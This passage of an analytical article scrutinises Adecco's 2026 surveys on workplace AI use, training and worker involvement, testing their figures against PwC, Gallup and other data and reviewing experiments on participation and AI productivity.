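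PwC's 2026 survey supports one of Machuel's main complaints. It found AI use up 10 points and access to learning and development resources down 8, according to the summary of PwC's announcement. Adecco, with a different sample, found a similar fall of 10 points, though in training completion rather than access. The shortage seems worst among the workers PwC places in the "engine room", who lack scarce skills and have made less progress with AI. Only two in five of them say they have the learning resources they need, according to *'Engine room' workers being left behind, says PwC* (Woollacott, 2026). They make up 57% of the workforce, calculated from the sizes of PwC's other three groups.

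### Why a worker might call a chatbot an agent

Adecco's figures for agents resemble PwC's figures for AI in general. PwC found that 54% of workers surveyed in 2025 had used AI in the past year, rising to 64% in 2026. Adecco's figures for agents were 64% and 74%, 10 points higher both times. If Adecco's respondents were really describing their use of any AI, its focus on office workers could easily account for the difference. This isn't proven, but it is a simpler explanation than three quarters of workers having taken up agents by the summer of 2026.

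The evidence on agents points the same way. HR Dive reports that only 6% of PwC's respondents said in 2025 that they used agentic AI daily, compared with 14% for generative AI, which produces text, images or code on request. Adecco's 74% probably includes occasional users, so it doesn't directly conflict with PwC's 6%. A chatbot can do the tasks for which people most often use AI at work, which Gallup found in the second quarter of 2026 to be writing, research and problem-solving (Kemp, 2026, *Organizational AI Adoption Jumps Six Points*).

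Respondents could easily make this mistake without being careless. Europa Press describes the agents in Adecco's survey as AI "capable of performing tasks autonomously" (in translation). Someone whose chatbot searches the web for several minutes and returns a table comparing five suppliers could fairly say it fits that description. Software companies also sell many products as "agents", including some that only answer questions. Some respondents who said yes certainly do use agents in the strict sense, but nobody can tell how many without the definition Adecco showed them.

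Such confusion might also help explain why some national figures rose so fast. Adecco's figure for agents went from 47% to 71% in Switzerland and from 70% to 91% in Spain within a year, while Gallup's American figure for all AI rose by 8 points. Workers in both countries may have adopted agents very quickly, or many may have been using the same tools as before and had learned to call them agents.

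A press release from Akkodis, Adecco's technology business, is another reason for doubt. The release, carried in Europa Press' *Las empresas no están preparadas para la próxima ola de la IA* (2026), describes chief technology officers as still preparing for agentic AI in December 2026. It also says that 66% of professionals use generative AI daily, while Gallup puts daily use of any AI at 44% even in the American technology industry. Machuel's loose statement in Fortune that three quarters of workers "use AI at work" may therefore be closer to the truth than the more precise claim about agents, at least for the office workers who dominate Adecco's sample.

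### How workers can use AI in companies that have not adopted it

Adecco's July announcement of the Altermind white paper gives a very different impression of how far AI has spread. It gives two conflicting figures for the share of American firms with AI in core workflows at scale, 18% and fewer than one in ten, and puts the European share at 20%. It doesn't give a source for these figures or define "at scale".

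The European figure may be mislabelled. Eurostat, the EU's statistics office, found that 20% of EU businesses with at least ten employees used any AI technology in 2025, a much easier test than integration at scale. If the 18% also counts firms that use AI at all, both American figures could be right, with fewer than one in ten firms using it at scale. Gallup's data are compatible with the lower figure. In May 2026, 14% of employees in organisations with AI strongly agreed that it had transformed how work gets done there. About 47% of employees worked in such organisations, so roughly 7% of all employees strongly agreed.

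Low adoption by firms and high use by workers can both be true, partly because most firms are small. Suppose ten firms have 1,000 employees each and ninety have ten each. If only the ten large firms adopt AI, the adoption rate is 10%, but those firms employ 92% of the workers. Gallup confuses the share of firms with the share of workers when it writes that 49% of American organisations have begun integrating AI. Its survey found that 49% of employees say their organisation has done so, and the share of organisations could be far lower.

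The surveys also set very different thresholds. Gallup counts an accountant who asks a chatbot to tidy up an email every few months as an AI user. The accountant's firm would presumably have to build AI into the way it prepares accounts to count as having AI in its core workflows, so it could fall short even if every employee used AI for emails.

Some workers also use AI without their employer's involvement. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) describes Gene Walinski, a 70-year-old Home Depot worker in Florida who uses an AI assistant to help answer customers' questions. Walinski consults it about once an hour on a personal phone, according to Briefly, mostly about less familiar electrical supplies. A survey of workers would count Walinski as a daily user, but a survey of firms would miss this use because the company does not need to have bought or installed anything.

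In February 2026, 50% of American employees told Gallup that they used AI in their role, but only 41% said that their organisation had integrated it (Kemp, 2026, *Rising AI Adoption Spurs Workforce Changes*). At least 9% of employees were therefore using AI without saying that their employer had adopted it, and the true share is higher unless everyone who reported integration also used AI. Some of these employees may have been using a system their employer provided without knowing about any wider adoption, since about one in five of all employees surveyed were unsure whether their organisation had integrated AI.

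## What executives and employers say

Machuel's complaint that companies are leaving their workers behind is based partly on what companies report about themselves. Adecco surveyed 2,000 senior executives in 13 countries and published the results on 21 May 2026, six months before the Fortune article. The executives oversee more than 8.6 million workers, an average of 4,300 each, so the survey probably describes mostly large companies, although a few giant employers could account for much of the total.

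Half of the executives head either human resources or technology. LHH's *Why clear CHRO priorities keep stalling in 2026* (2026) lists 500 heads of human resources, 500 heads of technology, 500 chief executives, 250 heads of operations and 250 heads of finance. The first two groups should know more than their colleagues about training and AI, but they are also assessing their own work.

Adecco surveyed 1,100 executives in the nine European countries, 300 in the United States, 250 each in Australia and Japan, and 100 in Canada. Australia therefore counts for almost as much as the United States, which has more than ten times as many workers. The survey included no executives in China, India or Brazil, and its six industry groups leave out banking and insurance, where office workers use AI heavily.

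### How executives rate their own leadership

Adecco Group reports that 22% of the executives are highly confident that their organisation is developing the digital and "future-ready" capabilities it needs to keep pace with change. The figure is low partly because it counts only high confidence. The share in Switzerland was 12%, according to the Swiss announcement (Adecco Group, 2026), but the margin of error is about 6 points because there were only 100 respondents there.

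Just 31% of executives say that their leadership has enough AI skills and knowledge to understand the risks and opportunities. In 2024, 46% of workers agreed with almost the same statement in an Adecco survey. Executives seem to be harder on company leaders than workers were, which does not fit well with a headline about bosses who fail to understand. The comparison is loose, though, because the surveys are two years apart and a leader who knew enough about AI in 2024 could easily have fallen behind by 2026.

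The 31% also combines answers that differ by a large and slightly suspicious amount between types of executive. In LHH's *AI is rewriting work faster than workforce planning* (2026), 42% of heads of human resources say that leaders know enough. In Akkodis' *CTO confidence in scaling AI falls for third straight year* (2026), 44% of heads of technology say so. Those two groups supply about 430 of the roughly 620 executives who make up the 31%. Only 190 come from the other 1,000 executives, who head their companies, operations or finances. Either these executives are less than half as likely to think that leaders understand AI, or Adecco and its subsidiaries counted the answers differently. LHH shows that respondents rated statements about their company's use of AI on a scale of agreement, so one release may include weaker agreement than another.

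Akkodis reports that confidence in scaling AI among heads of technology also fell, from 82% in 2024 to 48% in 2026. Machuel's "orchestration" depends on dividing work between people and AI, but LHH reports that only 36% of companies have clearly defined which tasks should go to each. In the Akkodis research, 57% of heads of technology said they use AI to help decide this.

### The job cuts that executives expect

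Machuel writes in Fortune that large-scale job losses from AI "just have not materialized". The executive survey supports his account of job losses so far. LHH reports that 77% of heads of human resources say AI has not reduced their headcount, and only 21% of heads of technology told Akkodis that it has reduced theirs.

But Machuel leaves out LHH's finding that, among the same executives, 39% of the heads of human resources expect AI to reduce headcount within 12 months and 31% are already removing layers of management. Those who expect cuts may not have planned them, and the 39% figure doesn't distinguish a company that cuts two jobs out of 4,000 from one that cuts a thousand. The omission is still striking in an article about whether leaders are honest and considerate towards their staff, because the people predicting the cuts are the ones who run staffing.

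Only 36% of executives say their talent strategy (their plan for hiring, developing and keeping staff) clearly shows that AI will create opportunities for workers and not replace them. Adecco treats this mainly as a failure to communicate, but some of the other 64% may expect AI to replace some of their workers. At those companies, a clearer message about opportunity would mislead workers, and early notice of job cuts would help them more.

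### Where the 36% and the 39% come from

The 36% figure reappears in a different form in Machuel's Fortune article. He reports that three quarters of workers use AI and that the share completing training has fallen, then writes that organisations are falling short. Just 36%, he says, "explain to employees how AI creates opportunity for them", and 39% give workers a direct part in redesigning jobs. He introduces the passage as "our latest research", and the only survey he has described by that point is the one of 40,500 workers, so most readers will assume that these figures come from workers describing their employers.

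Both figures were in Adecco's May announcement as answers from executives. Considering job redesign alone, workers could have given the same answer a few months later. In Adecco's 2025 worker survey, employers involved 41% of "future-ready" workers and 24% of "mainstream" workers in redesigning work, according to UNLEASH's *One in three workers ‘future ready’ as comfort with AI-based work grows* (2025). If the mainstream workers are everyone else, the overall share was about 30% (0.37 × 41% + 0.63 × 24%), and a rise to 39% in a year would be conceivable.

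However, the 36% and 39% that Machuel cites are almost certainly the May figures. It is very unlikely that both would match to the percentage point by chance. EconoTimes mentions neither in its account of the November results, and Machuel gives them as shares of organisations, which fits the executive survey better. The tables in Adecco's full November report would settle the matter, and it would be unfair to say that Machuel mixed two surveys until someone has checked them.

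If he did, the two figures are leaders' accounts of themselves and don't directly measure what workers have noticed or resent. They also cover fewer countries and bigger companies than a reader would suppose, and they predate the summer when the workers answered.

The executives' answers may even strengthen Machuel's criticism of employers. Executives have little reason to understate how well they treat their staff, so the 61% who do not say they involve employees in job redesign are fairly good evidence of a real gap. The 39% who do say so deserve more doubt. An executive at a company with 4,000 workers could truthfully answer yes after inviting 50 of them to a workshop, while the other 3,950 would tell a survey that nobody had asked them. This may be why the leaders' 39% is higher than the workers' 30% from the year before.

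The change of wording also matters because a talent strategy is a plan that most employees will never read. A company could include opportunities in its strategy without telling staff about them, or explain a new system to staff without having such a strategy. Adecco Group's *The human premium*, the web page for the executive report, has a result closer to what Machuel describes. Among companies that Adecco classes as future-ready, 80% had communicated AI's impact on roles, against 38% of the others. Only 6% of companies were future-ready in 2026, down from 10% the year before, so the overall share that had communicated this impact was about 41%. That is slightly better than 36%, but an "impact on roles" can be bad news rather than an opportunity.

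Adecco Group's earlier report, *Are business leaders ready for a more human era of AI?* (2026), published in April, marks figures from workers with one asterisk and figures from executives with two, but leaves several numbers unmarked. One of these is the claim that "only a quarter of workers" had received training in using AI at work. This matches the 25% in Adecco's 2024 worker survey but is far below the 77% that Adecco now gives for 2025. The Swiss announcement of the executive survey includes, among the executives' answers, the claim that fewer than half of employees understand how their work contributes to the company's success. It doesn't specify whether employees reported this or executives guessed it.

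### Adecco's comparisons of leaders with workers

Adecco argues that leaders and workers are not aligned, citing two contrasts between their views.

| Subject | Executives, published May 2026 | Workers |
|---|---|---|
| AI agents in workflows within 12 months | 45% expect this | 30% expect this |
| Working alongside agents | 39% believe employees would be comfortable | 70% feel ready |

The first contrast compares answers given at different times. A footnote to Adecco Group's announcement attributes the workers' 30% to its October 2025 report, which used a survey of workers from July and August 2025. Their "next 12 months" therefore ended in the summer of 2026. Adecco has not published the dates of the executive survey, but if the executives answered in early 2026, their 12 months ran into 2027. They would then have seen another half-year of new products and been asked about a later deadline,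 so they would expect more agents even if they otherwise agreed with their workers.

The 30% figure may also be wrong. UNLEASH reported from the same 2025 survey that 55% of employees expected their employer to integrate AI agents into their workflow within 12 months. If that is the comparable figure, workers were 10 percentage points more likely than leaders to expect agents, the reverse of Adecco's gap.

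The 30% may cover only workers who manage nobody, which could reconcile the figures. If three fifths of the 2025 respondents supervised others, as in 2024, about 72% of supervisors would have had to expect agents for the average to reach 55%. Adecco Group reported in 2025 that leaders and managers were more comfortable with agents than entry-level staff were, but a 42-point gap in expectations would be very large. Adecco may instead have counted only the most confident answers in one figure and all favourable answers in the other.

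The question is ambiguous for people who believe they already have agents, and 64% of workers in the same survey said they used them. Someone who works with an agent every day might answer yes, the employer will integrate agents within a year, or no, because it already has. The 30% figure could therefore count some of the most experienced users as not expecting agents.

Executives' answers depend heavily on wording too. In Microsoft's *Work Trend Index Annual Report* for 2025, 81% of leaders expected agents to become a moderate or extensive part of their company's AI strategy within 12 to 18 months. Adecco's figure, published a year later, was 45%, but putting agents into a department's daily work is much harder than putting them into a strategy. Microsoft, which sells agents, also allowed up to six months more.

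### Whether leaders underestimate their workers

The second contrast, between 70% of workers and 39% of leaders, is wider, but the two figures measure different things. This weakens Adecco's reading of the gap as a sign that "workforce readiness may be stronger than leaders assume".

Adecco's finding that 39% of leaders say their employees would be comfortable working with agents does not by itself show that leaders underestimate their staff. Even if 70% of the staff at every company were ready to work with agents, and every leader knew this, leaders thinking of the majority would say yes and leaders thinking of the other 30% would say no. The result could then be 39% without any leader underestimating anyone. To test whether leaders are wrong about their staff, Adecco would need to ask them what percentage of their employees feel ready and compare each answer with what that company's employees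 say.

Adecco also describes the 70% inconsistently. In the announcement, it is the share of workers who feel ready to collaborate with AI agents. On the report's web page, it is the share of "non-line managers" who are already comfortable collaborating with AI. "Non-line managers" probably means employees who manage nobody, though it could also mean managers without a team. Being comfortable with AI is a much lower bar than being ready for agents, since someone who likes drafting letters with a chatbot might be very uneasy about software that sends the letters itself. The announcement has no footnote for this figure, so its date is also uncertain.

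If Adecco's reading is right, it raises a problem for the Fortune article. In May, Adecco suggested that workers were readier than their leaders believed and that communication was the problem. In November, Machuel named "workforce readiness and cultural resistance" as major barriers to adopting AI. Both can be true if workers are willing but untrained, and Machuel does say that the workforce is broadly open to change. But if workers are willing, the cultural resistance is hard to explain unless it comes from managers.

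LHH reports that 33% of executives said a lack of executive understanding of new technology holds back digital transformation, making it the most commonly chosen obstacle. An inability to scale digital solutions quickly (30%) and a shortage of in-house technology talent (29%) followed. Heads of technology told Akkodis about missing technical skills (32%), uncertain returns (31%) and a lack of urgency in the business (27%). Staff resistance is not among the leading obstacles in either list. It may appear further down, and executives may not hear much about it, but these answers support Machuel's criticism of leaders more than his worry about resistance.

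### The World Economic Forum's estimate

Machuel cites the World Economic Forum's Future of Jobs Report 2025 to show how much training companies will have to provide. According to the report, if the world's workforce were 100 people, 59 would need training by 2030. Employers expect to train 29 of them for their current jobs and 19 for other jobs in the same organisation, while the remaining 11 are unlikely to get the training they need. The 19 here is unrelated to the 19% in the Fortune headline.

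The estimate rests on the expectations of more than 1,000 employers, most of them large. The Forum did not test workers' skills or track what happened to them. Employers know their own plans, so their answers are useful for the next year or two, but to forecast to 2030 they have to guess which skills they will want after several more generations of AI. They answered before the report's publication in January 2025, when few companies had any experience with agents. Their answers also covered every reason for retraining, including ageing populations and the move to cleaner energy, so the 59 is not an estimate of AI's effect alone.

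These answers are also weak evidence about 100 typical workers. A large share of the world's workers farm, trade for themselves or work for very small businesses, and big employers have no special knowledge of what those people will need to learn.

Machuel also softens the part about the 11 in his summary, writing that they "risk being left behind", which could suggest that they are unable to keep up. In the Forum's report, they are at risk because employers do not expect them to receive the training. Employers could lower that number by training more people.

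## Whether training and involvement make workers readier for AI

Machuel advises employers to train their staff in AI and give them a say in redesigning their jobs. His evidence comes from comparing people in the worker survey who had training or a say with those who did not. Adecco treats the differences as effects of training and involvement, writing in the summary line of its press release, *The Adecco Group Global Study* (2026), that training, worker involvement and human-centred leadership "determine success of AI adoption".

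### The gaps within the worker survey

| What workers reported | With the practice | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Willing to adapt to changing environments | 96% of those involved in redesigning their work | 29% of those not involved |
| AI makes them more productive (AI users only) | 93% of those who completed AI training | 47% of those who did not |
| Comfortable with AI-related changes | About 92% of those with clear information on how AI is changing their job | 15% of those without it |
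| Comfortable working alongside AI | 51 percentage points higher among trained workers | Level not published |
| Time saved per day | 20% more among those with well-integrated AI | Level not published |

The figures on adapting, productivity and time come from EconoTimes, and the 51 points come from Machuel. Europa Press reports the 92% for Spain and says it is in line with the world average.

These gaps are suspiciously large. A 67-point difference is about what one might expect between supporters of rival parties on a party question, but here it supposedly comes from being consulted about one's job. It is also hard to reconcile with Adecco's other figures. In 2024, 71% of workers told Adecco they were "willing to be flexible and adaptable to adjust to changing environments". If that share was unchanged in 2026, about 63% of workers must have been involved in redesigning their jobs (0.63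 × 96% + 0.37 × 29%). But only 39% of executives said they involve employees directly, and the 2025 worker survey implies that about 30% of workers were involved.

Adecco may have compared only the two ends of a scale, such as workers who strongly agreed that they were involved and workers who strongly disagreed, and left out everyone in between. That is likelier than 39% being right, which would mean that only 55% of workers were willing to adapt in 2026, down 16 points in two years. Machuel would be unlikely to call that workforce "broadly open to change". Adecco could clear this up by publishing the group sizes, which EconoTimes notes are missing from the announcement.

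The 2025 survey gives another reason for doubt. The shares that UNLEASH reported imply that about half of the workers involved in redesigning work were "future-ready", compared with 31% of the others. This test is stricter than willingness to adapt because future-ready workers must agree with other statements too. Even so, the difference between a 19-point gap in 2025 and a 67-point gap in 2026 suggests that Adecco changed the question or the groups.

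The result on integration is vague in a different way, because the time savings are given as percentages without a number of minutes. Workers with well-integrated AI saved 20% more time worldwide, 30% more in Spain and, according to Corriere del Ticino's *L'uso dell'IA al lavoro esplode in Svizzera, il 71% vi fa ricorso* (2026), 60% more in Switzerland. If workers with poorly integrated AI save 50 minutes a day, 20% more is another ten minutes, but if they save five minutes, it is one. Similarly, Adecco says that workers with well-integrated AI are seven times less likely to feel overwhelmed, which could mean 5% against 35% or 1% against 7%.

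The comparison is also close to circular. Workers judged for themselves whether AI was well integrated into their work, and saving time is an obvious sign of good integration. Someone who has to copy text between three programs will probably report both poor integration and little time saved.

### The fall in training

The share of workers with AI training fell from 77% in 2025 to 67% in 2026. Machuel treats this as a sign that employers are neglecting their staff just as AI use grows. PwC's finding that access to learning resources fell by 8 points partly supports his view, but Adecco's figure has other possible explanations.

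The five countries added in 2026 could account for little of the fall unless Adecco also cut its samples elsewhere. The total sample grew by only 3,000, from 37,500 to 40,500. If the original 31 countries had kept the same number of respondents and the same 77% trained, the world figure would have fallen only to 71% if nobody in the new countries had any training (0.77 × 37,500/40,500), and to 75% if half of them had.

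The fall in the share is harder to explain, because anyone who had completed AI training by the summer of 2025 had still completed it a year later. If the question was whether workers had ever had training, the share could drop 10 points only if a great many trained people left the workforce or untrained people joined it. So either the question covers only recent training, or the two surveys reached different kinds of people.

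The fall could also come from the spread of AI. The published accounts present the training figures as shares of workers, but Adecco may have asked only those who use AI. In 2025, 64% of workers said they used AI agents, and 77% of those users is 49% of all workers. In 2026, 74% said so, and 67% of those users is 50% of all workers. If Adecco asked only these users about training, the share of all workers with training did not fall, and the newer users had not been trained yet. Employers would still have a problem, because training would have lagged behind AI use, but they would not have cut it back.

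The level of training Adecco reports is hard to reconcile with other evidence. In October 2025, LSE's *AI boosts productivity by the equivalent of one workday per week* reported that 68% of employees had received no AI training, based on a survey of nearly 3,000 workers and 240 executives. Adecco's figure for the same year implies that 23% had none. Perhaps many of Adecco's respondents counted brief instruction, such as a half-hour video, as training.

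### Stress and productivity targets

The worker survey's results on stress are its closest measure of AI's toll on workers. In Europe, the Middle East and Africa, workers who say they perform at their peak were more than twice as likely to have become more stressed over the past year, Europa Press reports. Worldwide, 82% of peak performers say their company is setting new productivity targets tied to AI use.

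Adecco's published results do not establish that AI targets are driving the best workers too hard. About 80% of these workers have such targets, but the results do not include the share for other workers. If that share is also about 80%, having targets is unrelated to peak performance. The results on stress and on targets also cover different parts of the world.

The stressed workers are not clearly unhappy either. In the same region, 27% of the most satisfied workers say they perform at their peak, compared with 3% of the least satisfied. Someone who has just taken on a bigger job might well report high performance, satisfaction and more stress, whether or not the job involves AI.

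In 2024, 40% of workers surveyed by Adecco said they had felt burnout in the past year from working too hard, which Adecco described as similar to 2022 and 2023. The 2022 survey came out before ChatGPT, so burnout did not rise as chatbots first spread. Among workers who "feel vulnerable to AI", the 2024 figure was 62%. Adecco put people in this group if they were worried about AI or their job security and also said that AI had made them lose a job or consider a new profession. Losing a job would be stressful whatever the reason, so the extra 22 points cannot be put down to working with AI.

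### How a gap can appear without any effect

A selection effect is a difference between two groups that comes from who is in each, not from what happened to them there. An invented example shows how large it can be. Suppose a company has 450 enthusiasts, 98% of whom are willing to adapt, and 550 sceptics, 20% of whom are willing. The company asks 390 workers to help redesign their jobs. Managers mostly choose people who like the idea, so 380 of the 390 are enthusiasts, and the experience changes nobody's mind.

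| | Involved | Not involved |
|---|---|---|
| Enthusiasts | 380, of whom 372 are willing | 70, of whom 69 are willing |
| Sceptics | 10, of whom 2 are willing | 540, of whom 108 are willing |
| All | 390, of whom 374 are willing (96%) | 610, of whom 177 are willing (29%) |

This matches Adecco's result exactly, even though involvement had no effect. If the company involved all 1,000 workers, expecting 96% of them to be willing to adapt, it would still have 551 who were.

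The example is extreme, because few managers could sort their staff so neatly, and it doesn't show that involvement does nothing. But real companies do choose whom to train, and Adecco's own data show that training is far from random. In 2024, the share of workers who had completed AI training was 39% in aerospace and defence, 35% in technology and 16% in life sciences and healthcare. Adecco Group also found that the share "drops drastically" for junior and lower-paid workers. A senior software engineer has more uses for AI than a care assistant, and would probably report higher productivity from it with or without training.

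Readiness for AI can also lead to training and involvement. An accountant who finds that AI saves an hour a day has more reason to sign up for a course on it than a colleague who finds it useless. The survey would then link training to productivity, even though the productivity came first. Similarly, a worker who welcomes change is more likely to volunteer for a redesign workshop, and a manager may avoid inviting someone who is sure to object.

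Another problem is that the same questionnaire asks about both cause and effect. Workers who are content with their employer tend to answer favourably throughout. They remember the meeting where a manager asked for their views, and they also say they are willing to adapt. Unhappy colleagues at the same meeting may say that nobody consulted them. People who agree with statements out of habit also strengthen the apparent link between consultation and willingness to adapt, because they say yes to both.

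The 2024 survey seems to contain a strong example of this. Between 93% and 95% of the future-ready workers agreed that their employer regularly assessed their skills, discussed their progress, planned their career with them and invested effectively in their training, compared with 51% to 58% of all workers. The future-ready workers may have had unusually good employers. But it is at least as likely that people who had to agree with seven favourable statements to count as future-ready would also agree with other favourable statements.

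In *Shared Influence and Organizational Behavior* (1987), John Wagner and Richard Gooding pooled earlier studies of workers' participation in decisions. They found a much stronger link between participation and good results in studies where the same people reported both than in studies that measured the two separately.

Adecco's 2024 and 2026 results offer a rough test of whether training makes workers more likely to say AI has made them more productive. In 2024, 25% of workers had completed AI training and 73% of AI users said AI made them more productive. In 2026, 67% had training, and the figures of 93% for trained workers and 47% for untrained workers imply that about 78% of users found AI made them more productive. If training accounted for that whole 46-point gap, the 42-point rise in the share with training should have lifted the 73% by about 19 points (0.42 × 46), to 92%. It rose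 by about 5 points, even though AI improved enormously in those two years. Adecco probably changed the training question between 2024 and 2025, and it may not have asked the same group about training and productivity. Still, an effect close to 46 points should have produced a larger rise.

### Time saved and work produced

Workers report that AI saves them a lot of time. Adecco's survey found an average saving of one hour a day in 2024 and two hours in 2025. LSE found a saving of 7.5 hours a week among professionals who use AI. The consulting firm BCG (2026) found that 42% of frontline staff who regularly use AI say they save at least a full working day each week.

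If these savings were real and workers spent them on the same kind of work, employers would notice. Someone who does eight hours' work in six can produce a third more in a full day. Yet in October 2025, Adecco Group said in the title of an announcement that the perception of time saved "exceeds reality", and wrote that the reported gains were at odds with what many organisations experienced. UNLEASH quoted Machuel on the "clear disconnect" between how productive employees think they are and what their organisations measure. A year later, Adecco used the same kind of self-report as evidence that integrated AI delivers more value.

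Part of the trouble is that workers have to guess how long a task would have taken without AI. In 2024, Adecco Group asked users how much time AI saved them "per day", although 52% of those who used generative AI at work did so weekly or only occasionally. These users had to spread their savings over days when they did not use AI, and some presumably described a good day instead. A few large answers also have a large effect on the average. Only 6% of users reported saving three hours or more, but they account for about a quarter of all the time saved if each answer is counted as the midpoint of its band.

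People can badly misjudge how AI affects their productivity. In early 2025, METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, ran a trial with 16 experienced programmers, who worked on 246 tasks in software projects they knew well. METR randomly selected the tasks on which they could use AI. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) reported in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* that the programmers took 19% longer with AI but afterwards believed it had made them about 20% faster. The tools they used are now badly out of date, and METR's newer data, published in February 2026, pointed to a speed-up. The trial is still a useful warning about self-reports, because the programmers thought AI had sped them up when it had slowed them down.

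Workers' estimates can be closer to measured output where the work is easy to count. In *Generative AI at Work* (2025), Erik Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond studied 5,172 customer support agents at a company that introduced an AI assistant in stages. The assistant suggested replies in the agents' existing chat window. Company records showed that agents with access resolved 15% more problems per hour, with the largest gains among less experienced and less skilled agents. The study is good evidence that AI built into a job can raise output, though it did not compare the assistant with a poorly integrated version. The 15% gain is also well below the one-third gain that saving two hours a day would allow.

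Workers can also save time without producing more. About a third of workers in Adecco's 2025 survey spent the time they saved on the same tasks or on more mundane ones. BCG found that 66% of regular frontline users get little or no guidance on how to use saved time, and more than half do not use it for strategic work. Some people take longer breaks or go home earlier, which benefits them but will not appear in their employer's accounts.

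### Experiments on involving workers

The best way to find out whether involvement changes people is to choose participants at random, or at least by something other than their own enthusiasm. Psychologists tried this long before AI. Lester Coch and John French's *Overcoming Resistance to Change* (1948) reports the most famous attempt, at the Harwood pyjama factory in Marion, Virginia, where Coch was personnel manager. French was an academic psychologist.

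Harwood paid its workers by the piece and often changed their jobs. Workers resented the changes, which slowed them down and so reduced their pay. After earlier changes, 62% of the workers affected had either stayed below the standard of 60 units an hour or quit while relearning.

Coch and French varied how the factory introduced minor changes. Management told 18 pressers about their new method and piece rate, and answered questions. Thirteen folders heard why costs had to come down and chose representatives to help work out the new method. All the examiners, in one group of eight and another of seven, helped design their new jobs.

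The pressers' output stayed at around 50 units an hour. They quarrelled with management, and three of them (17%) quit within 40 days. The folders averaged 61 units an hour after two weeks. The examiners recovered within days and then worked about 14% faster than before the change. Nobody in the three participating groups quit in the first 40 days.

This resembles Adecco's claim quite closely, and the experiment measured output and resignations, not opinions. But it covered only 46 people. Coch and French matched the groups roughly instead of assigning them at random, and each group did a different job, so pressing may have been harder to relearn than examining. Kenneth Bartlem and Edwin Locke later argued, in *The Coch and French Study* (1981), that differences other than participation could explain the result, such as how fair the workers thought the new pay rates were.

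The most persuasive evidence came two and a half months later, when Coch and French brought 13 of the original pressers back together for another change of job and this time let all of them take part. They recovered quickly and passed their old level, and none quit in the following 19 days. These were the same people, so personality is a poor explanation. The test is imperfect, because the pressers who had quit were no longer there and the job was different.

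French tried again in a Norwegian shoe factory with Joachim Israel and Dagfinn Ås, but the results were weaker. *An Experiment on Participation in a Norwegian Factory* (1960) describes nine groups of four workers who changed to new products. Five groups had more say than usual, for example over which articles each group would make. Their output did not differ significantly from that of the other four. Attitudes improved somewhat, but mainly among workers who thought it was right for them to have that much say.

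French, Israel and Ås suggested that the Norwegian workers had decided matters that affected output less, and that informal limits on how much anyone should produce had kept the groups' output down. Both explanations matter for AI. Letting staff decide something minor, such as a new chatbot's name, is unlikely to achieve much, and workers who fear that higher output will lead to job losses have a reason to limit it even if they helped to design the system.

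Larger experiments since then have been moderately encouraging. Sherry Wu and Elizabeth Levy Paluck ran one in a Chinese textile factory for *Having a Voice in Your Group* (2022). Randomly chosen work groups replaced a weekly talk by their supervisor with a 20-minute meeting in which the workers discussed problems and set goals. After six weeks, their productivity was 10.6% higher than that of the other groups, and the gain lasted at least another nine weeks. In *Expectations, Wage Hikes and Worker Voice* (2022), Achyuta Adhvaryu, Teresa Molina and Anant Nyshadham randomly chose workers in Indian garment factories to give anonymous feedback after a disappointing pay rise. Those workers were about a fifth less likely to quit.

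Formal representation seems to do less. In *Voice at Work*, Jarkko Harju, Simon Jäger and Benjamin Schoefer (2025) studied Finnish laws that gave workers seats on company boards and, later, representatives on the shop floor. They compared firms just large enough to be covered with smaller firms that were not, and found no effect on resignations and at most small improvements in job quality. Many of the companies that tell Adecco they involve workers may mean something closer to this than to a weekly meeting about how to do the job.

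None of these studies concerned AI. Most followed factory workers whose output is easy to count, while Adecco's respondents mostly work in offices. The evidence on employers consulting workers about AI comes mainly from surveys. For example, the OECD report *The Impact of AI on the Workplace* (Marguerita Lane, Morgan Williams and Stijn Broecke, 2023) found that AI users whose employers consulted workers were more positive about AI's effects. That comparison has the same weaknesses as Adecco's.

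### Experiments on AI tools, training and redesign

The largest experiment on office AI tested only the effect of access. For *Shifting Work Patterns with Generative AI* (2025), Dillon, Jaffe and colleagues followed 7,137 workers at 66 companies for six months and randomly gave some of them Microsoft's Copilot, an assistant built into email, documents and meetings. Most of the researchers work for Microsoft, but they measured behaviour from software records rather than workers' estimates. In the second half of the trial, among workers given Copilot, the 80% who used it spent two fewer hours a week on email and worked less outside normal hours.

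The two hours a week saved on email is much less than the two hours a day that workers told Adecco they save, though Adecco's figure covers all tasks and newer AI. Dillon and colleagues also detected no change in the amount or mix of work that people did. Workers can answer email faster on their own, but they need others' agreement to shorten a meeting or hand over a task. This result fits Machuel's argument that tools achieve little until companies reorganise work around them, but it doesn't prove the argument, because no company in the experiment was assigned to reorganise.

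Hyunjin Kim, Dahyeon Kim and Rembrand Koning came closer to testing that in *Mapping AI into Production* (2026), an experiment with 515 start-ups. A randomly chosen half learned from case studies how other companies had reorganised their work around AI. These start-ups found 44% more uses for AI than the rest, and their revenue was 1.9 times as high. Start-up revenue varies widely, so the exact multiple is unreliable, but the result strongly supports teaching people how to redesign work, not only how to write a prompt. However, the people taught were founders, who have a freedom to redesign their companies that an insurance clerk taking the same course would lack.

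For ordinary employees, there is less experimental evidence on training, and the results are more mixed. In *Generative AI and Legal Aid*, Colleen Chien and Miriam Kim (2024) gave legal aid staff in the United States access to AI tools, and a random group also got extra help, including office hours and examples from colleagues. Staff with the extra help reported better results, but these were again self-reports, and people who have had personal attention may feel obliged to give a good review.

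Training looked less useful in an experiment with objective marking. Dell'Acqua, McFowland and colleagues (2023), in *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier*, randomly assigned 758 BCG consultants to work without AI, with GPT-4, or with GPT-4 and a short introduction to using it. On a product development task that suited the AI, GPT-4 raised the quality of work by 38%, or by 42.5% with the introduction, so the introduction added little. On a business problem that the researchers had designed to mislead the AI, 84% of consultants without AI found the right answer, compared with about 70% of those with GPT-4 and about 60% of those who also had the introduction.

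The training may have encouraged consultants to trust the AI when they should not have. Today's models would probably solve that problem, but they still make mistakes, and a course that only makes workers more comfortable with AI could leave them less likely to notice them. Those consultants would have looked like a success in Adecco's survey, which measures how comfortable and productive workers feel, not whether their answers are right.

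Encouragement from employers seems to get more people using AI, as Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard found in Denmark, but using it more doesn't necessarily improve their work. On this evidence, Adecco's advice to involve workers is sensible, provided that they get to decide something that matters to them. An employer might reasonably hope for fewer resignations and perhaps around 10% more output, but has no reason to expect willingness to adapt to jump from 29% to 96%. The case for generic AI training is weaker. Employers who buy it would do better to judge it by the quality of people's work afterwards than by how they feel about AI, and they could learn a good deal about its effects by choosing at random who takes the course first.

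## What Adecco's placement records show about hiring

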